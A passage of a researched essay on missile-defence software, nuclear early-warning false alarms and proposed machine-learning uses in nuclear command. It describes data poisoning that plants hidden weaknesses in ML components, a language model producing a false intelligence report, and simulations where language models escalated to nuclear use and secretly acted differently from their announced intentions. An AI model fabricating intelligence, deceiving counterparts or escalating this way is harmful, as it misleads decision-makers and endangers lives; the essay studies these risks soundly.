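Iran has since tested Israeli and American defences on a much larger scale. On 13 April 2024 it launched more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 attack drones and 30 cruise missiles at Israel, and on 1 October it fired more than 200 ballistic missiles. It attacked again in the 12-day war of June 2025 and in March 2026, during the American campaign Operation Epic Fury. In April 2026 the Missile Defense Agency's director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, told Congress that the defenders had defeated these attacks, and that the systems were now "battle-proven" and had saved thousands of lives (Collins 2026).

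The part of Collins's testimony most relevant to the 1985 debate concerns C2BMC, a program that does some of the work the SDI's battle management software would have done. It connects sensors and weapons that different makers had not designed to work together. Collins said that in the Middle East it allowed Aegis, THAAD and Israeli batteries to fire at missiles beyond the range of their own radars. A year earlier, he had told the Senate that the attacks of 2024 demonstrated "combat-proven interoperability". Parnas had listed the large number of separately built sensors and weapons as one reason nobody could trust the SDI.

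How many missiles got through is much less clear. Collins gave no interception rate for any of the attacks, and neither did the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, in its public report for 2025. DOT&E said that THAAD had shown its capability against Iranian missiles and that Aegis ships had engaged them. It said only that the Patriot showed "some capability" when Iran fired a salvo at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, and that it couldn't say more about the Patriot's performance because it had no access to the Army's data. If the Pentagon's own testers can't see the figures, outsiders have little reason to accept a precise rate from anyone.

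Any such rate would also depend on which missiles count. The Army's figure of nine out of nine in 2003 left out missiles that were not heading for a defended target. That is a sensible way to judge a crew, but it gives a higher rate than dividing missiles stopped by missiles launched. The Patriot's reputation from 1991 fell a long way after people studied the recordings. The recent figures may hold up better, but the first official claims are still open to revision.

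Iran has kept adapting. A ceasefire in April 2026 ended the spring fighting, but on 7 June Iran fired several waves of missiles at Israel, according to the Iran Herald's *MIDEAST-JERUSALEM-INTERCEPTOR MISSILES* (2026). By late July it was combining attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles while the United States ran short of interceptors, according to Turse's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (2026). The Pentagon was warning about its stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, and a former Israeli general expected that the shortage might change interception policy, according to Crissy's *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (2026). Although the shortage is not a software fault, a new policy on which missiles to let through would require new rules for assigning interceptors, and somebody would have to put those rules into the software or teach them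 to the crews during a war.

### Did these successes refute Parnas?

Bowyer reduces Parnas's case to three premises: nobody can know the specification, test the software realistically or repair it during an attack.

All three premises are much weaker for the defence of Israel. Each attack shows the engineers how Iran's missiles behave and serves as a realistic test of the defences. The engineers also had more than five months to change the software between the first two attacks, and more than eight months between the second attack and the war of June 2025, and they used the time. Collins described programmers sending THAAD crews a series of new versions during the fighting, and Navy teams working to shorten the delay between a battle and the next update for the ships. Israeli defence officials have described how their engineers improved the missile defences in the middle of a war, according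 to The Yeshiva World's *SMOKING GUN* (2026). Parnas had said that software becomes trustworthy through this kind of use and repair, so most of the success in Israel supports his general account of software.

Updating software in wartime is also risky, because a correction can introduce a new error. The test office therefore wanted the changes to THAAD's software to go through proper operational testing, but an army under fire may reasonably decide that it can't wait.

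The April 2024 attack is harder for the critics to explain. Collins called it the largest combined attack of its kind in history up to then, so the defenders had never fought a battle like it. Yet they seem to have avoided anything like the catastrophic first-battle failure that the congressional study feared for the SDI. The critics can answer that the separate parts were far from new. The Patriot had been used in two wars with Iraq and was in use in Ukraine, and Aegis had more than twenty years of intercept tests behind it. But the parts had not been combined on that scale before, and by the official account the combination worked. Anyone who took Parnas to mean that people can't build a large, distributed battle management system should give up that part of the claim.

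The result also lends some support to the Eastport panel. Aegis, THAAD and Patriot can each operate alone, with their own radars and crews, and the network improves their combined performance. This is close to what the panel called loose coordination. If C2BMC had failed in April 2024, the batteries could still have fired, though with less range and warning.

### "Proven" against what?

Ten years before these attacks, official US policy was to deploy defences that were "proven, cost-effective, and adaptable". Slayton argued at the time that no defence can be both proven and adaptable. Officials called a defence proven when it had done well on a test range, and adaptable when they could move it quickly to another region or connect it to other systems. But software that works in one setting may fail after a small change in how people use it, so each move makes the test results weaker evidence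 that the defence will work.

She gave three reasons why a test range is a poor guide to a battle. First, the targets usually behave predictably, and if one doesn't, testers don't count the result. About 11 percent of missile-defence tests between 2002 and 2008 produced no usable result because the target malfunctioned. Second, test crews know the missile will come within several hours, while crews in a war may have to wait for weeks. Third, testers keep other aircraft away, while the sky over a battle is full of them. Each of these differences had caused the Patriot to fail. Scuds corkscrewed in flight, the system's clock drifted when it ran for a long time, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly fighters.

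Slayton did not think that success in battle settles the matter for good either. She accepted that the newer Patriot was "truly proven against a particular set of targets" after 2003, but saw no assurance that it would do equally well against others. Taken strictly, her argument would mean that no weapon is ever proven, since no two battles are alike. But engineers have to generalise from something, and the Patriot, Aegis and THAAD all seem to have worked after being moved to Israel and connected to Israeli systems. Her argument is more useful as a reason to ask which missiles a "proven" defence has faced, in what numbers, and what else was in the sky. "Battle-proven" is a fair description of THAAD against the missiles that Iran has fired so far. GMD has never been used in battle, and the successes of other systems against other missiles are very little evidence that it would work.

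### How a nuclear attack would differ

Conventional and nuclear defence differ mainly in how much failure the defenders can tolerate. Slayton notes that in the Second World War, air defences could deter bombers by shooting down 10 percent of them. A city can survive a few conventional missiles, so a defence that stops 90 percent of them is a great success. That rate is much less impressive against nuclear warheads. The American Physical Society considered an attack by ten North Korean missiles. If a defence had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, and the chances were independent, it would stop all ten only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). For an even chance of stopping all of 200 missiles, the number that Iran fired in October 2024, it would need about a 99.7 percent chance of stopping each one.

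The United States would also have no series of attacks to learn from. Iran has fired its missiles repeatedly, so defenders have seen what they can do. North Korea has never fired an intercontinental missile at the United States, and it can keep some of its methods hidden until it does. One method is to enclose the warhead in a balloon and release empty balloons beside it. According to the American Physical Society, engineers could probably test this well enough indoors, where no American sensor would see it.

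Some conditions of a nuclear battle don't occur in any other kind of war. An attacker could set off a warhead high above the atmosphere to blind the defence, or design its warheads to explode as an interceptor approached. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across, and radars would have trouble tracking anything behind it. The Pentagon found in 1963 that even much smaller and thinner clouds caused tracking errors averaging 4 km in radars of the type GMD relies on. The explosion would also fill the sky with infrared light, which might prevent the kill vehicles from finding their targets. Engineers can put their best estimates of these effects into a simulator, but they have no recent battle or flight test to check those estimates against.

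## How have early-warning computers failed, and what stopped the errors?

Early-warning systems run continuously, so engineers have had decades to learn from mistakes, yet both the American and the Soviet systems have reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. The computer scientist Alan Borning, who wrote the main technical analysis of the period, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), thought the worst errors were mistakes in the specification, because nobody can foresee every situation a very complex system will meet. On 5 October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the American system reported a massive missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty because nobody had considered the moon when specifying the system. According to a well-known story, a senior officer asked where Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that the Soviet leader was in New York.

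In 1979 the American warning satellites and radars sent their data to NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a backup post in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent data straight to all four posts, so officers could compare that data with NORAD's analysis. NORAD's new computer system had more than ten million instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). That was about as many as the early estimate for the SDI.

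Officers dealt with doubtful signals in conference calls at three levels. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the system for the Senate, counted 1,544 routine calls in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). Officers held the more serious "threat assessment conference" four times between October 1979 and June 1980. The causes were an old rocket falling out of orbit, exercise data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. Nobody had ever called the highest-level conference, which would have included the president.

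### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) says operators saw the signs of a strike designed to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The attack looked realistic because the data came from software that simulated one, which technicians were using to test the new computers. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, since the simulated data had moved "inexplicably" from the test to the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

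The main document in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) is a memo from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explaining to President Jimmy Carter how officers had caught the error. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display.

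Brown wrote that officers took less than six minutes to determine that the alarm was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes, although the test data ran for only three. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article on a US Space Force website, adds that commanders notified the president. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably more accurate. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing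 in secret, less than two weeks after the event, and Carter would certainly have known whether anyone had notified him.

Brown banned technicians from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million. Before the centre opened, test data got into the live system twice more, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes. On 5 March 1980, the computer of a new radar, not yet in service, matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent out test data as real.

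People recognised the second error immediately because they were expecting a test. The organisers had told all users about it 72 hours in advance, turned on warning lights in the command post and kept a telephone line open to everyone. A unit set up that year still opens such a line for each exercise, and Smith reports that none of its exercises has caused an incident.

### June 1980: a chip and a badly designed message

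NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip in the computer that prepared the messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. A line check that should have read "000" could arrive as "002" or "200". Borning noted that the designers had not used any of the standard methods for catching such errors, such as adding a number calculated from the rest of the message so that the receiver can tell if anything has changed on the way.

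NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack. NORAD also had no display of the data it was sending, so its officers couldn't see the mistake.

On 28 May the false numbers appeared for only six seconds, and nobody raised the alert. On 3 June they lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), pieced together the timing from declassified documents:

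| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a routine conference |
| 24 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
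| 26 | A flying command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Borning, who did not have these documents, thought officers had cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. The longer figure comes from Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980).

Hart and Goldwater found that officers had three reasons to disbelieve the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the screens at each command post showed something different. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed, and people there could presumably tell that this was false.

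The alert lasted half an hour, which is hard to explain if the officers knew within minutes that the data were wrong. The senators reported that the Pentagon's duty officer called the more serious conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous. He thinks officers kept following their checklists, which had no entry for a display that nobody trusted, and he concludes that having a person in the loop guarantees very little. SAC's order to start engines is easier to defend than the decision to call a conference that sent another aircraft into the air, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and a crew can switch the engines off again.

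NORAD then added a program to catch the error if it recurred. The error returned on 6 June, when engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The new program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

Later changes dealt with the design as well as the chip. Messages used to test the lines no longer looked like attack warnings, a program compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it, and NORAD got a screen showing the messages it sent. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers, at least under most conditions.

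These changes may not have fixed every cause of the errors. Brown reported that NORAD couldn't make the suspect chip fail again in tests. Podvig points out that random 2s don't explain why one screen showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and another showed 6 on 6 June. In 1985 GAO found that false events had not stopped. Brown also worried that officers who had seen several false alarms might ignore a real one.

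### Why a calm day may be a poor test

Borning agreed with most reviewers that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. The officers had time to think, and their procedures required confirmation from an independent sensor. But both alarms came when no one had a particular reason to expect a war, and he doubted that officers would blame a computer as readily during a crisis.

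He also thought of the American and Soviet forces as a single system in which each side reacts to the other. On 3 June one chip led about 100 bomber crews to start their engines. If the Soviet Union had seen this and readied its own forces, American sensors might have picked up real activity that seemed to confirm the false alarm. As far as was publicly known, the two command systems had never both been on high alert at once, so nobody had tested how they would affect each other. Daily use had tested early warning only in peacetime, not in the conditions where a mistake would be most dangerous.

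Borning described a night in 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports. These were of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that together they might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The four reports were weaker evidence than they seemed because they were not really independent, since everyone was interpreting them in the light of the same crisis.

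### September 1983: five missiles

Computers on the ground caused both American alarms, while the satellites reported correctly. In the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, the error began with the satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system the Soviet Union had recently put into service. The computer reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm (UPI, 2019).

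The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds above an American missile field, at an angle that made it resemble rocket exhaust to the satellite's sensors. The computer's checks didn't catch the error because the satellite had detected real, bright infrared light. Petrov later said he doubted the alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he did not fully trust such a new system. He decided within minutes that the alarm was false, but he was far from certain until the missiles would have come within range of Soviet radar and the radar showed nothing. Engineers later arranged to check such signals against a satellite in a different orbit, which viewed the same area from another angle.

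Petrov's part is easy to exaggerate, since he controlled no missiles and his superiors could also have waited for the radar. His reasoning also depended on the assumption that a real American attack would begin with many missiles. By that test, the 1979 exercise data, which showed 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive, would have looked real, and he would have dismissed a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

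The Soviet government kept the incident secret. Borning wrote four years later that he could not find out whether the Soviet system had ever failed in this way. Other countries may have had alarms that are still secret.

### RYAN: a model that looked for war

Another Soviet programme, called RYAN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, began with the assumption that the West might be planning a surprise attack. In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). Officers abroad watched for signs such as lights burning late in government offices.

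The KGB also had a computer model, which *WarGames for real* (2015) blames for feeding Soviet fears. According to a secret 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, based on what Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The analysts considered 60 percent safe and anything below 40 percent dangerous. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent.

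This score measured weakness, so it was a warning of war only if weakness invites attack. That assumption seemed plausible in a country that Germany had invaded by surprise in 1941. But nobody could check the weights against experience, because there had never been a nuclear attack of this kind. A bad year for the Soviet economy could bring the model closer to predicting war even if the United States had done nothing.

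The reports from abroad had a similar problem. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, his colleagues in London sent them without believing them. Moscow then treated those reports as evidence.

Historians disagree about how much RYAN mattered, especially during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. The 1990 report concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* notes that the report gave weight to Gordievsky's account. But American intelligence analysts had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real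 danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles also argues that the exercise never came close to causing a war, and that RYAN was not yet fully working. The documents published in 2018 show that some senior Soviet officials were afraid, "to varying degrees", but it is much less clear that the computer's score contributed to their fear.

### Would an AI have believed the exercise?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) discusses an AI that combines all the early-warning data to decide whether an attack is under way. Herbert Lin, who had questioned missile-defence software in 1985, argues that this AI "would almost certainly" have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack, because a realistic exercise supplies all the sensor data that an attack would produce. Someone had to look outside those data to see that the warning was false.

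If exercise data and real attack data are identical, a machine-learned component will give them the same score. More training would not help and might do harm. Nobody has recordings of a mass nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the component on simulated attacks labelled "attack". The exercise data of 1979 might have closely resembled those training examples.

The 1979 alarm doesn't quite fit Lin's description. The simulated data reached NORAD's display, but the satellites and radars kept sending real data to the other command posts. An AI that took its input only from NORAD's computers would have received a consistent picture of an attack. One that also received data directly from the sensors would have had the contradiction that officers noticed within a minute, but its designers would still have had to make it treat the contradiction as a sign of a fault. So "almost certainly"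 is too strong for an AI connected to everything, though it may be right for one that receives only the combined picture.

In 1987, Borning warned about "data fusion", the automatic merging of many sources into one display, which engineers were already working on. He feared that people would have ever less time to check the result, and that the computer would reach its limits without any warning to its users. Fusion could also hide disagreements between sources, which had revealed that both American alarms were false.

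Lin's argument fits the error of 6 March 1980 better, because the test data entered at the ground station that handled the satellite's signals. To recognise that error, an AI would have needed some of what the people knew:

- **The test schedule.** It would also need the actual position of every test switch, since a record of the planned position would have been wrong that day.
- **The origin of each message.** Sensors could add a code to their data that a simulator cannot copy.
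- **The state of each sensor.** The AI would need to know whether a satellite or radar was working, and what it was reporting by itself.
- **A way to ask.** Officers could telephone a radar station and find out what its crew was seeing.

Together these would probably have exposed the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. They would have done little in September 1983, when nobody was running a test and the satellite was sending a genuine signal. Exposing that alarm required a different kind of sensor and enough time for it to report. Political information might have helped too, as Khrushchev's visit to New York did in 1960, but RYAN shows how easily people can read such information as evidence of what they already fear. And no list of things to check would have included the moon until it had caused a false alarm.

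An AI could also use the record of past errors. If an exercise and an attack produce the same data, the data can't help tell them apart, so the odds depend on how often each occurs, as in the base-rate calculation. Test data appeared as real in the live system three times between November 1979 and March 1980, and no Soviet attack came. An AI that took this into account should have treated data that looked exactly like an attack as probably coming from a test. But it would also have dismissed a real attack, unless it could find out whether a test was under way.

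## Where is machine learning used or proposed in early warning and nuclear command?

The AI that Lin imagined does not seem to exist yet. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The following June, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI to analyse intelligence and help plan operations in Iran.

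### Possible uses

Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, discusses many possible nuclear uses of machine learning in *On the Precipice* (2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists. The table sorts the main uses by function. The last row covers intelligence work outside the nuclear system, where armed forces most clearly use machine learning already.

| Function | What the component would output | Who would act on it | Status at the end of 2026 |
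|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | A judgement on whether a flash or a radar echo is a missile | Officers at a warning centre | Automated software in use, but it is unclear how much of it learned from data |
| Attack assessment | An estimate, from all the sensors together, of whether an attack is under way and how large it is | Senior officers, who advise the president | Research |
| Decision support | Forecasts of how an enemy would react to each option | The president and advisers | Proposal |
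| Planning | Revised strike plans, and estimates of which forces have survived an attack | Military planners | Proposal |
| Maintenance | A forecast of which part will fail next | Technicians | Proposal |
| Communications | A new route for a message, or an alarm about an intruder | The network itself, or its security staff | Some cybersecurity work under way; automatic rerouting a proposal |
| Intelligence outside nuclear command | Labels on objects in images, or written reports | Analysts and commanders | In use |

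Automatic sensor processing is much older than the current interest in AI. By the 1970s, the software for American warning satellites could recognise the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust without human help. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes today's warning systems as semi-automated.

According to Hays, engineers are exploring whether AI could combine the sensors' reports and recognise when they have a harmless cause, such as space debris or reflected sunlight. Such a component, if it worked well, might have recognised the Soviet alarm of 1983 as false. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with similar algorithms for its own purposes.

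Decision support would work like a wargame running almost in real time. Officials would enter a possible American move, and the program would forecast the enemy's reply and perhaps suggest options the officials had overlooked. Planning tools might be most useful after a first strike, when commanders would need to know quickly which submarines, missiles and bombers they still had.

In communications, the component might act on its own output. If an enemy jammed one link, software could reroute a message faster than any operator could. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing programs that defend important military networks on their own. The only nuclear example of progress that Scharre and Depp mention is AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

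Hays sorts possible uses by risk, in a list he calls illustrative. He puts maintenance forecasts, sensor condition checks and training simulators in the low-risk group. Rerouting messages is a medium risk, because a new route could leave out someone who should take part in a decision and so pass authority to someone else. The high-risk group includes any launch without human authorisation. It also includes automated threat assessment by models that nobody can understand or check, if this leaves people less time to decide.

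His paper therefore describes attack assessment as both a promising use and one of the most dangerous, depending on what happens to the output. A mistake wastes some time if the component flags a strange signal for an officer to investigate, but it could start a war if the component is used to warn of an attack and people have no time to check.

### Do warning systems already use AI?

Sarah Mineiro told the CSIS debate in January 2025 that AI was already used in early warning, and called this "just kind of a blanket fact". She said it helped to process images and signals, analyse data from missile-warning sensors, and run the certified systems for warning and attack assessment. Shanahan's statement eight months later seems to contradict her.

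They were probably talking about different things. Under the broad legal definition that Mineiro used, even the simple three-sweep launch detector could count as AI, and warning systems have contained software of that kind for decades. She did not name any machine-learned component, and she warned the audience that her case was "probably a little exaggerated for the purposes of debate". Her claim is plausible if AI means automation in general, but it is weak evidence that the systems contain machine learning.

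In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, told senators about opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI and machine learning in the design of nuclear systems, in testimony quoted by Hays. His wording implies that a gap remained, so machine learning probably did not yet have a large role.

### The case for wider use

Cotton wanted that to change. He said his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that it needed data scientists who knew the technology and could work with secret information. He also promised that AI would remain subordinate to people.

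Mineiro made a fuller argument at CSIS for allowing AI almost everywhere in NC3 except in the decision to release a weapon. Her main reason was to give the president more time to think. The sensors produce far more data than people can read, and computers could classify objects and calculate their paths sooner.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest the gain might be smaller than she hoped. Officers spent the time checking whether the attack was real, which faster processing would not have shortened. In a real attack, when the sensors agreed, faster processing could be more useful.

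She also thought AI could improve wargames, exercises and planning in peacetime. These uses are easier to justify because people have time to examine the results and reject them.

### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre argued the opposite side at CSIS. Nuclear command has to meet the "always/never" standard, and he thought no AI system came close. Accuracy of 80 or 90 percent may be good enough for many jobs, but not for nuclear command. He also expected AI to fail in a crisis even if it worked well in peacetime, because there are no data from a nuclear war to train it on.

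An enemy who tampered with the training data could plant a hidden weakness in a machine-learning component. The component would behave normally until the enemy exploited the weakness, so testers would be unlikely to find it by running the system under ordinary conditions.

Scharre answered the argument about time by saying that leaders might not know whether to trust the result. If an algorithm predicts an attack five minutes before the older system would have, but the president and advisers spend those minutes arguing about whether the algorithm is reliable, they have gained nothing and may be more confused than before.

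He accepted some uses. He thought machines do well when data is plentiful and everyone agrees on what counts as a better result, and he would trust them most with tasks that are the same in war as in peace. An autopilot that lands a bomber meets these conditions. He also accepted software that finds mobile missile launchers in images, but he thought a system that predicted a surprise attack "would be a terrible application". The KGB's RYAN model was an early attempt at something similar.

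The two speakers' views were closer than the motion suggested. By the end, Mineiro wanted AI mainly for recognising patterns early in the process and considered it less suitable for choosing a response. By Scharre's tests, a component that recognises the exhaust of a single rocket might be acceptable, because test firings and space launches provide real examples, but one that decides whether several such signals amount to a nuclear attack would not be. The hardest question is who or what should combine the signals, and Mineiro's description of warning and attack assessment seems to include that step.

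Heather Williams, who chaired the debate, asked Mineiro whether investigators could always find out who was responsible if AI had contributed information and something went wrong. He conceded, "No. You would not."

### A route around the nuclear system

Shanahan takes a position between these two. He thinks AI could make early warning more consistent, help verify arms control agreements and make warheads safer. But he expects the dangers to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces people's role in them. AI could also be destabilising if it worked too well, because a country that could reliably find its enemy's submarines might be tempted to strike first, and the enemy might fear such a strike.

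Shanahan's main concern is AI outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence programs feed into them or could. He considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter these neighbouring systems. A president might then make a nuclear decision without knowing that AI had shaped the evidence. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

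In 2025 he warned that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were too unreliable for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship and came close to boarding it (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

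The story rests on four anonymous sources, and Biddle's headline goes further than the evidence. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious incident, but it might not have led to war. The error also did not involve early warning or nuclear command. It still supports Shanahan's point, because a false report about nuclear weapons reached commanders through a tool that nobody would list as part of NC3. A person was in charge of the tool throughout.

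### What governments have promised

In a paper submitted to the United Nations in 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. A warning of attack may be the most important information a president ever receives, so the natural reading of "informing" is that the promise covers warning assessment as well as the launch order.

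Later international statements were narrower. The US State Department put nearly the same words into a draft declaration on the military use of AI, but the published version contained no reference to nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the information used to make that decision. Scharre called China's agreement a huge diplomatic win, but said the next step was to work out what it meant in practice.

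The US Congress added a statement of policy to the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year. According to Hays, it says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and gives three examples:

- the way the weapons work;
- the checks that an order really comes from the authorities;
- the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision.

None of the three is about judging whether an attack is under way. Cotton made a broader promise in March 2025, that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. But he made it in testimony as a commander, and it is not a law or a treaty.

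*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 all the nuclear-armed states but Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, had said in some form that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven include Russia, although Williams had said at CSIS in January 2025 that Russia had historically been reluctant to join such a statement.

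Under these promises, a machine could not launch missiles by itself, but it could still write the attack assessment. Even the broad wording of 2022 requires only human "control and involvement", and a government could say that an officer provides both by reading the machine's conclusion and passing it on. Mineiro's proposal to use AI almost everywhere except in weapons release could therefore satisfy all of these promises. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* still called for agreements that would turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

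### Russia and China

There is little public evidence of how Russia and China are using AI in nuclear command. Mineiro said that both had invested heavily in AI and had different thresholds for using strategic systems. Hays thinks the United States should expect both to put increasingly sophisticated AI into nuclear command. These are reasons for concern, but they don't show that either country has a programme to do so.

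A government might also have a reason to automate and to let its enemies know. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable when backed by an automated system, because people have less chance to back down. But Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a country is reducing human oversight could make a crisis more dangerous. Outsiders would struggle to check whether that belief is true, since they can't tell from a promise of human control what the software does.

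### Language models in simulated crises

No government has announced a plan to let a language model decide whether to wage nuclear war. But a model could influence officials who use it for advice, so researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models act as the leaders of invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues write that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that a few of the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

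#### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power in a crisis, over 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

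Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how often it reached each level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent |

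All-out war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. When a model made a nuclear threat, the other side backed down only about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testers who saw only the games without a deadline would have thought it cautious, much as short tests had hidden the Patriot's clock error. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the story, because no scenario was run both with and without one.

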